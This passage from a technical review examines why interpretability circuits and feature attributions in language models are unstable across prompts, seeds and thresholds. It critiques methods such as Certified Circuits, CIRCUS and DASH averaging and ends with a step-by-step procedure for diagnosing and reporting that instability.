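Wu and colleagues argue that circuits change under rephrasing because different templates activate different circuits. They took 1,000 prompts from many templates and found a circuit for each prompt separately. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely between the groups.

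Noisy scores can't easily explain this pattern, because noise would also reduce the overlap within groups. The difference between the groups must come from the prompts. This difference doesn't show that the model solves the same problem in two ways, because the task differs between templates. In one template, the prompt is "The teachers the parent", and the corrupted version changes the last word to "parents". The model predicts the verb from that word and may not need information from earlier tokens. In another, the prompt is "The senators like to watch television shows and", and attention heads have to bring information about the subject from the start of the sentence.

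Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits of these two prompts, whose circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the "teachers" prompt, the "senators" circuit gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the correct one. The "teachers" circuit worked fairly well on the "senators" prompt, where it gave the correct form a probability 0.26 higher than the wrong one, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

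Other results show less separation. In small models trained on computer code, circuits from different templates had average Jaccard indices between 0.21 and 0.45, which means that circuits of equal size would share between a third and three-fifths of their edges. Chance alone would give an index of about 0.03, because each circuit contained about 5% of the edges.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be challenging, since a task can appear in countless templates. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible. The experiments don't support that stronger claim, because a limited number of circuits might still cover an unlimited number of templates.

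Alternatively, the circuits may differ but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", which the model has to continue with D. They kept the task fixed and drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

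Circuits from different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found in only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs within a band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. The researchers conclude that the method samples from a set of interchangeable circuits, because a model with redundant pathways can work with different sets of edges.

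The researchers also ran the tests on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablations had shown that the rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. The negative result on the copying task is therefore informative, although the transfer test could have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points. The study doesn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

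Circuits don't always transfer this well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for variants of the same task, then tested each circuit on the other variants. Only 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Both studies can be right, because changing the tokens in a copying task may leave the mechanism unchanged, while changing the form of the problem may alter it. Low overlap between circuits can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should test whether each circuit works on the other's prompts.

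The transfer test has to keep only the selected edges. A common alternative keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

Overlap also depends on the size of the components that make up a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of heads and feedforward layers shared most of their components even when the tasks were unrelated. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent within it. High overlap between circuits made of heads and feedforward layers is therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism.

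Comparing the scores of all edges avoids the cutoff, but researchers still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) makes this comparison in Gemma-2-2b for 64 kinds of addition problem, grouped by the number of digits in each operand. When the required rank correlation was 0.4, all the circuits fell into one family. At 0.6 there were about five families, and near 1 each kind of problem had its own.

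Some of these families seem to reflect real differences. Problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number fell into separate families. In some cases, swapping the operands changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for different circuits. Their method optimises a subgraph to perform a task with all other edges set to zero, and penalises edges that an earlier subgraph used. For the name task in GPT-2 small, they found two subgraphs, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Both chose the correct name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.04.

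Subgraphs A and B share 96 edges. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, but it is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random subgraphs of these sizes would share. It is also doubtful that A and B are independent mechanisms. Removing A's edges from the full model lowered its accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the other remaining edges interfere with B. The optimisation also puts the model in a state that it never enters in normal use. The result shows that each subgraph can do the task alone, but the full model may not use it that way.

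Repeating the search from 20 random starts, without the penalty, gave circuits of 987 edges on average, of which only 20 appeared in every run. For this task, the results fit a small core of edges plus many replaceable ones, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against a common core. If each run had picked its edges at random, even one edge would be extremely unlikely to appear in all 20. When Chen and colleagues intersected more circuits, the remaining edges still reached over 90% accuracy with only 11 left.

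Mixing templates may explain part of that core. Chen and colleagues found a three-edge path within the 11 edges that reached 86.7% accuracy on its own. When they banned all three edges from the search, they found no circuit above 80%. But when they searched separately on prompts that begin "Mary and John" and prompts that begin "John and Mary", with John as the repeated name in both, they found working circuits without any of the three.

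The number of possible circuits also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce, and a stricter requirement rules some out. With a different search method, Chen and colleagues found that the lowest overlap between runs was 0.06 when a circuit only had to give the right answer, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons on two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. For each subset, Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the simpler question whose answer is Simba, and checked whether the model then preferred Simba to Scar. Among the questions where replacing the full group's activations changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in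 common could each change it on their own in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

Simple addition can produce this result as well as redundancy can. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the correct answer by 1. If the preference starts at 4.5, any five neurons change the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it starts at 7.5, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and the group is too small to contain two separate sets of eight.

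Yavuz's data fit this explanation fairly well. Separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions where the initial preference was below 4, but for only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this dividing line after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects were also nearly additive, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs clearly interacted. Several sets of neurons can therefore produce the same change in the answer even when no two neurons are substitutes for each other.

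### Retrained models

A circuit that passes all these tests may still be specific to one trained model. Bali and colleagues compared attention heads between retrained copies of a model and found that heads in the middle layers matched worst. They had 50 copies of most architectures but only five of each version of GPT-2 small. They looked for each head's best match within the same layer, and searching all layers raised the stability scores only slightly.

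Redundancy among heads can raise this stability score while making attributions less stable. If all eight heads in a layer attend to the previous token, each has an excellent match in every other copy, so the score is high. But an attribution analysis could credit a different one of the eight in each run. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours most and those in the middle layers least. This could partly explain why the score dips in the middle layers, and it suggests that redundancy within a layer isn't the cause.

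AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights a little at each step, made heads in the deeper models more stable than Adam did, with almost no change in prediction quality. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, so stability scores from different sets of prompts aren't directly comparable.

Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation was −0.51 for GPT-2 small trained with Adam and −0.82 with AdamW, but each figure comes from only 12 layers. For the two-layer models, the reported correlations of 1 and −1 are meaningless because any two points lie on a line.

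The size of the stability gap between the heads and the residual stream is hard to interpret because the study scores the two differently. The score for the residual stream doesn't change when the activations are rotated, while the score for heads requires individual heads to match.

Two copies of a model can have similar attention weights but different circuits, because heads that attend to the same tokens can write different information to the residual stream. To test whether a circuit survives retraining, researchers would have to run circuit discovery on each copy, match the components by what they do and ablate them.

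### Testing whether components replace each other

Low overlap between runs can have several causes, so a test for redundancy has to examine the specific edges that changed. Suppose edges e and f each appear in some bootstrap circuits but rarely in the same one. A researcher can replace e with f and test the circuit on held-out prompts. This test needs two controls, one that removes e without replacing it and one that replaces e with a random edge whose score is about as close to the cutoff. If the circuit works equally well without e, the swap provides no evidence about redundancy.

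The next step is to ablate e and f together in the full model and compare the effect with those of ablating each alone. If the joint effect is just the sum of the small single effects, e and f are two weak edges near the cutoff. If it is far larger, they can probably replace each other, and a good circuit needs at least one of them.

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of ablation on their three-edge path. Removing any one edge from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, and removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Simple substitution doesn't explain this very large interaction, because the edges follow one another on a single path and cutting one should already break it. An accuracy of 31% is also worse than guessing between the two names, so removing two edges must push the model towards the wrong one. Ablating random pairs of edges in the same way would show how unusual this pattern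 is.

Substitution still doesn't show that correlation causes the swaps, because two edges can substitute for each other when both are active even if they are rarely active together. To test this, a researcher could compare two equal-sized sets of prompts, one where e and f are both active and one where only one of them is. If correlation causes the swaps, they should be much more common in the first set. If they are just as common in the second, small samples or approximate scores are more likely causes, and using more inputs or exactly scoring the few edges near the cutoff should reduce the swaps.

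The name task in GPT-2 small is a good place to start because earlier work has identified heads that compensate when others are removed. If redundancy makes the task's circuits unstable, those heads should swap places with the main ones across bootstrap samples more often than other heads with equally borderline scores swap places.

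## Reporting groups, subspaces and consensus sets instead of single features

If two features keep swapping ranks between runs, a researcher can report something that doesn't depend on which one ranks higher, such as a group of features, a subspace, an average over many models, or a list of the components that nearly every run selects. Each of these options gives up some detail and protects against a different kind of change.

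| What the researcher reports | What stays stable | What the report gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A group of correlated features | The group's total effect, when credit moves between members | Which member matters |
| A subspace | The region of activation space that several latents share | The individual latents, and when they fire |
| An average over retrained models | The scores, when the model's seed changes | A description of any one model |
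| A dictionary of recurring latents | The latents, when the autoencoder's seed changes | Latents that only some seeds find |
| Components that most subsamples select | The list, when a few examples change | Components with good substitutes |
| Connections that survive several thresholds | The circuit, when the threshold changes | Weaker connections |

### Crediting a group

The earlier regression on 100 inputs had true weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. If we add a feature C that has a true weight of 0.8 and is uncorrelated with both, C has the largest weight, but A or B gets a larger estimate in about 39% of samples. The estimated total for A and B has a standard error of only 0.10, so the group {A, B} ranks above C in about 92% of samples. The group ranking is more stable, but it doesn't show that C matters more than A or B alone.

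Researchers usually form groups by setting a cutoff on the correlation. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, every pair within a group has to reach the cutoff. Suppose features A and B have a correlation of 0.8, as do B and C, but A and C have a correlation of 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.7, B can be grouped with A or C, but the three can't form one group. If the researcher puts B with whichever has the higher estimated correlation, sampling error determines the choice, and B may be grouped with A in one sample and C in the next, which makes the grouping no more stable than the ranking it replaced.

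If the correlation cutoff is too high, features that substitute for each other end up in separate groups, and credit still moves between those groups. Stability becomes trivial if the cutoff is too low, because a group that contains every feature always gets all the credit. Unlabelled text is plentiful, so a researcher can estimate the correlations from far more inputs than the attribution uses. The researcher can then check whether the conclusion holds at two or three cutoffs.

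Joint ablation tests whether a group's members act together, which adding up their separate effects can't reliably show. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that removing a geometrically defined cluster of 318 latents from Pythia-70M raised the prediction loss by 1.07 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). The experimenters also split each latent's contribution into a part along the main direction of the activations and a part at right angles to it. Removing only the first part from the whole cluster raised the loss by 0.13 nats, and removing only the second raised it by 1.24, more than removing both. For a similar cluster in GPT-2, the separate effects of the two parts added up to 2.14 nats, but removing both raised the loss by 2.39. Adding separate effects can therefore overestimate or underestimate the joint effect.

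It also helps to measure what else the group affects. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) studied a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. Ablating a cluster of latents tuned to one orientation of a striped pattern made that orientation much harder to decode but barely affected the others. This is good evidence that the cluster carries information about that orientation, but not that its members are interchangeable.

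### Reporting a subspace

When two autoencoders divide the same plane into different latents, their single ablations can disagree. In the earlier example of the point (3, 1), removing the latent along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), and removing the one along (1, 1) leaves (1, −1). Removing the whole plane leaves (0, 0) in both cases. In general, the ablation is

x′ = x − UUᵀx

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Every such choice of U for the same subspace gives the same result.

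Gerasimov and colleagues found further evidence that unstable latents share a region across seeds. They trained a classifier to recognise one autoencoder's unstable latents from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on a different autoencoder. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7 on both. If about 10% of latents are unstable, labelling every latent as unstable would score only 0.18.

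A subspace has to be small to be a useful explanation. On average, a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains k/d of a random direction's squared length. That share is 1.3% for 10 dimensions out of 768, but 62% for 475, which is about how many dimensions the unstable latents in GPT-2 spread over. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap by 62% on the same measure, and ablating one would remove much of everything else the model represents.

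A subspace also doesn't show when its latents fire. In one of Li's checks, a copy of each autoencoder kept its decoder directions but had its encoder directions shuffled among the latents. The original and the copy spanned the same subspace, and the decoder directions of matched latents had a cosine similarity of 1, but no matched pair had similar enough ablation effects to pass the test.

A group of latents may span a subspace without representing anything jointly. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for groups whose activations encode a mixture of several possibilities, and describes a "tiling artifact" in which each latent covers a different part of the subspace. Its main test, applied to 13 promising clusters and three null clusters, is whether position within the subspace predicts more than the best single latent does. If the best latent predicts just as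 well, the researcher can report that latent and drop the subspace.

### Averaging over retrained models

Averaging attributions across models suits claims about a class of models. Caraker and colleagues propose DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) as a remedy for the conflict in their impossibility theorem. It trains M models independently, computes each feature's importance in every model and reports the mean. If a score has variance σ² across seeds, its mean has variance σ²/M, so averaging 25 models cuts the standard deviation to a fifth. Symmetric features have the same expected score, and DASH reports them as tied.

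Sorting the averages isn't enough to produce that tie. The difference between two symmetric features' averages shrinks as M grows, but it is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so two ensembles would order the features differently half the time. The researcher therefore needs a rule for ties. Caraker and colleagues compute

Z = |mean difference| / (s/√M)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference across models, and treat the pair as unresolved if Z is below 1.96. This rule wrongly separates about 5% of truly symmetric pairs. It also leaves unresolved any pair whose real difference is too small for the number of models.

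In their simulation with a correlation of 0.9, single models disagreed on 18.7% of pairs within a group, and averages of 25 models disagreed on 3.7%. Exactly symmetric pairs would have flipped 50% of the time, so most of these pairs must have had some consistent difference for the averages to find. That difference may come from the data sample. If new training data also change the scores, the variance of the average is

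v_data + v_seed/M

and no number of seeds reduces the first term.

Ordering two features with close scores can require many models. M must be at least 2.71σ²/Δ² to keep the chance of a wrong order to 5%, where Δ is the true difference between the scores and σ is now the standard deviation of that difference across models. For "worst perimeter" and "worst area" in the breast cancer data, Δ is about 0.15σ, so about 120 models are needed. The published flip rate for this pair is 29.8% with 25 models, which contradicts the paper's summary that 25 models bring the rate below 1%. With 50 models the published rate is zero, but the formula implies about 25%. The breast cancer experiment seems to have had only 50 models, in which case every "ensemble of 50" was the same one.

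The full DASH procedure in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* trains 200 models with random settings, discards the inaccurate ones and averages up to 30 that rely on different features. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, this was no more stable than averaging over seeds (both scored about 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the best single model). On the breast cancer data, DASH scored 0.925, seed averaging 0.862 and the best single model 0.376, so most of the gain came from averaging. Selecting for diversity also changes what the average describes, because the selected models disagree more than they normally would.

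Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, recommend averaging the predictions first and explaining the combined model. Averaging explanations reduces their variance, but if every model shares the same kind of error, the average shares it too. They work this out for a score that measures how much accuracy falls when the model has to be refitted without a feature. For B models whose outputs have correlation c, and ignoring sampling noise, explaining the combined model multiplies the error by

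c + (1 − c)/B

compared with averaging B explanations. With ten models and c = 0.5, this is 0.55. The advantage depends on the score, though, and was negligible in their experiments with one that replaces a feature by values drawn to fit the other features. Their goal is also different from that of DASH, because they want to know which variables matter in the world and not what a class of models tends to learn. Nor does their remedy remove the effect of correlation. A near-duplicate still scores almost zero, because refitting without it costs little.

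Neither kind of average describes a particular deployed model. If half of the models are 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and half are 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂, both average weights are 1, but no model has those weights. For debugging a single model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting that model's scores alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

For internal features, a researcher also has to match heads or latents between runs before averaging their scores, and some have no match. Explaining a combined model doesn't avoid this, because averaging networks' predictions doesn't merge their internal features. Suppose a latent scores 1 whenever it appears but has a match in only half of the retrained autoencoders. Its average is 1 if researchers skip the runs without a match and 0.5 if they count those runs as zero, so they should report the reappearance probability with the average.

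### Pooling latents across autoencoder seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues use reappearance probabilities to build a new dictionary. They go through the latents of several GPT-2 autoencoders in order and add a latent to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every latent already in it is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled latent appears in the source autoencoders. The 16,384 most frequent latents initialise a new autoencoder, which they tune on about two million tokens.

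The new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Starting from the least frequent latents instead gave a worse result than starting from random directions and training for equally long. These are the scores on SAEBench:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Pooled autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
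| Removing a spurious cue | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The differences are small and mixed, and the largest relative drop is on the benchmark where Chanin found that scores fell as training progressed. Pooling therefore seems to improve stability in this set-up with little loss of quality.

Tuning partly undoes the selection. In one run, every selected latent had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before tuning, but some had lower probabilities afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help reconstruction. Researchers therefore have to measure stability again after tuning, because the pool's figures no longer apply.

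The pool can also depend on the order of the autoencoders. Suppose latent B has a cosine of 0.75 with both A and C, but A and C have a cosine of only 0.13 with each other. If B comes first, B is kept and the other two are rejected. If A comes first, A and C are kept and B is rejected. Comparing two dictionaries built from separate sets of seeds would show how much this matters. The comparison should include ablation effects, since the pooling rule compares only directions.

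### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep only components that a circuit-finding method selects on nearly every random part of the data. Their procedure works with any such method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability p.
2. Run the circuit-finding method on the remaining examples and note which components it selects.
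3. Repeat this many times (they use 1,000) and calculate how often each component appears.
4. Label a component "in" if its frequency is reliably above a threshold τ, "out" if the share of runs that leave it out is reliably above τ, and "abstain" otherwise.

The certified circuit contains only the components labelled "in". "Reliably" here means according to a statistical test that accounts for the number of components and has an overall error probability of 0.1%. For an image classifier, 1,000 repetitions took only 2.4 times as long as finding one circuit, because the method could store each image's scores and reuse them.

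The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.9, log 0.55/log 0.9 is 5.67, so r = 5.

If someone replaces five examples, a random deletion removes all five with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, leaving the same data as if no edit had been made. The edit can therefore change a component's frequency by at most 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. A component that started above 0.95 stays above 0.54, so a majority of runs still select it. With six replacements, the lower limit would be 0.48, which doesn't guarantee a majority.

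The proof establishes less than the theorem states. According to the theorem, a component labelled "in" keeps that label after any r edits, and according to the plain-language summary of *Certified Circuits*, the selected circuit won't change. But the proof rules out only a reversal, where most runs on the edited data omit a component that the method had labelled "in". If a component's frequency falls from 0.95 to 0.54, it no longer meets the threshold, so the method would abstain on it and leave it out of the new circuit.

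The published results compare certified circuits with ordinary ones, each at the size where it is most accurate. Size is the share of channels kept in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and the share of edges kept in GPT-2 small. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

| Model and data | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
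| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% at size 70% | 95% at size 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% at size 40% | 94% at size 34% |
| GPT-2 small, names | 100% | 100% at size 30% | 100% at size 13% |
| GPT-2 small, years | 100% | 100% at size 4% | 100% at size 1% |

The circuits are substantially smaller, but their accuracy on images doesn't show that they explain the model. Anani and colleagues test the circuit for crocodiles only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. A circuit that classifies 94% of images correctly when the model classifies only 7% of the same images correctly can't faithfully explain the model's mistakes. When finding the circuit for digital watches, the method abstained on channels that respond to hands and wrists. Leaving them out raised the accuracy, but if the model uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation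 of the model should include those channels.

The gains also vary. On a vision transformer, the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two percentage points in peak accuracy. For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues chose the threshold and deletion probability from nine combinations based on how well the resulting circuits performed, which gives the certified circuits an advantage.

The main image results use a deletion probability of 0.6, which gives a radius of one edit. The radii for GPT-2 small go up to 59, but they are hard to interpret. Those experiments used 100 prompts per task and deletion probabilities of up to 0.99. At 0.99, a subsample keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsamples keep none, so no component could pass a threshold of 0.9 unless the procedure treats empty subsamples specially. The larger radii also make different tasks constrain each other. A dataset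 with 50 prompts from each of two tasks is within 50 edits of either task's full dataset. If the guarantee holds at a radius of 50, a component labelled "in" for one task can't be labelled "out" for the other, however different the tasks are.

Anani and colleagues also repeated the certification 40 times on 100 ImageNet classes and found a mean Jaccard index of 0.973 between the resulting circuits. Random circuits with a third of the channels would have an index of about 0.2. But the repetitions used the same trained model and images and differed only in their random deletions. With 1,000 deletions, a frequency near 0.95 has a standard error of 0.007, so only components very close to the point where the label changes can switch between repetitions. More deletions would bring the index closer to 1 even if the circuit changed completely with new images. Their comparison of circuits found on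 ImageNet with those found on other image collections is a better test of stability. In that comparison, certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones.

The method can fail when components are correlated. Suppose the model computes max(a, b), and the circuit-finding method selects component A in half of the runs and B in the other half. Neither component is selected or omitted in more than 95% of runs, so the method abstains on both. The certified circuit then contains neither and lacks a function that the model needs. With more than 20 interchangeable components and one selected per run, each would be absent from over 95% of runs, so given enough deletions the method would label them all "out".

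As in stability selection, a single dataset can also favour one of the two by chance. With a deletion probability of 0.6, this would push one frequency above 0.95 in about 4% of datasets. With 0.9, it would almost never happen, because each subsample contains so little of the data that a chance advantage in the full dataset has little effect. A higher deletion probability therefore makes the method less likely to select one arbitrarily and more likely to omit both.

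As with vote splitting, the solution is to count selections for a group {A, B} defined in advance. The proof still applies because it works for any yes-or-no result calculated from the dataset. The final circuit should then include either the whole group or one member that passes a test on held-out data.

### Circuits that survive several thresholds

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the pruning settings instead of the data. It starts from an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph's nodes come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but stands in for the model's feedforward layers. CIRCUS prunes this graph with several combinations of node and edge thresholds, then calculates the share of combinations in which each connection survives. Connections that survive in every combination form the core, others that survive in at least half are "contingent", and the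 rest count as noise.

The threshold combinations must not produce nested circuits, because the core would then be the strictest circuit. Parekh avoids this by pairing a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and a loose node threshold with a strict edge threshold. With nine such combinations, the pruned graphs had an average Jaccard index of about a third.

Parekh reports that the core is about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. This matches counts of 625 connections out of about 25,000, which seem to come from three nested combinations, where the core is just the strictest circuit. With nine combinations, the core retained 81% of the influence (the sum of the connections' absolute weights) in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. The conference abstract of *CIRCUS* instead reports that the core is 28 times smaller and retains 86% of the influence.

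A bigger problem is that the experiments can't have measured influence consistently as the paper defines it. In one analysis, the core has 78% of the influence and the contingent connections have 45%, which adds up to 123%. In another, a random sample of the union's connections, the same size as the core, beat the core on 13 of 50 Gemma prompts. That sample was a fortieth of the union, so it should carry about a fortieth of the union's influence and could hardly beat a core with 81%.

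Activation patching provides better evidence. Parekh copied the core nodes' activations from one prompt into another with a different answer and measured the shift towards the first prompt's answer. The shift was 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes in the union, so the core produced 57% of the union's effect. A connection's stability correlated only weakly with the effect of ablating it (rank correlation 0.29).

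The scores in the graph never change, so CIRCUS doesn't split votes between substitute features, but it also can't detect an arbitrary division of credit between them. If feature A has all the credit in the graph and its substitute B has none, A survives every threshold. CIRCUS supports the claim that a connection doesn't depend on the pruning threshold. Other tests are needed to tell whether the connection would survive new prompts or a retrained transcoder.

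### An order of work

These remedies work best once a researcher knows which kind of instability is present. The following steps, taken in order, separate the causes, and each has its own signs of trouble.

1. State the claim and the kind of run it has to survive: new prompts, new settings, new autoencoder seeds or new model seeds. A mismatch shows when the reported stability comes from repetitions that changed nothing the claim depends on.

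2. Measure activation correlations on separate text and define groups at two or three cutoffs before looking at any scores. Groups that merge, split or exchange members between samples are too uncertain to report. If one group contains most of the features, the cutoff is too low.

3. Score each feature alone and each group jointly, with random groups of the same size for comparison. Redundancy shows as a joint effect much larger than the sum of the single effects, and counteracting features show as single effects with opposite signs. If the result changes greatly between replacement with zero and replacement with values from another input, the ablation itself may be distorting the model.

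4. Resample the inputs and repeat the whole analysis, including any filtering, while keeping prompts from the same template together. Two substitutes each have a middling frequency, but the pair's frequency is near 1. Lists that become steadier with more inputs point to a small sample, lists that agree only within a template point to mixed prompts, and lists that settle under exact scoring point to rough scores.

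5. Retrain the autoencoder or the model if the claim requires it. If the latents change but their subspace stays similar, consider reporting the subspace. If directions match but ablation effects don't, don't carry the attribution over to the match. If every model has a component that does the job but its position varies, claim the function and not the location.

6. Report each group's joint effect, the selection frequencies of the group and its members, what varied between runs, and the agreement expected by chance. A high Jaccard index with a lift near 1 is no better than chance. A stable list that performs poorly on held-out prompts may have lost components with good substitutes.

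A report on latents A and B might read as follows. Latent A was in the top 50 of 16,384 latents in 54 of 100 bootstrap samples, B in 44, and at least one of them in 97. A random list of 50 latents would include at least one of the two about 0.6% of the time. Ablating either latent alone lowered the model's margin for the correct answer by less than 0.1, and ablating both lowered it by 1.2. All runs used one model and one autoencoder, so the result may not hold for latents from another seed.
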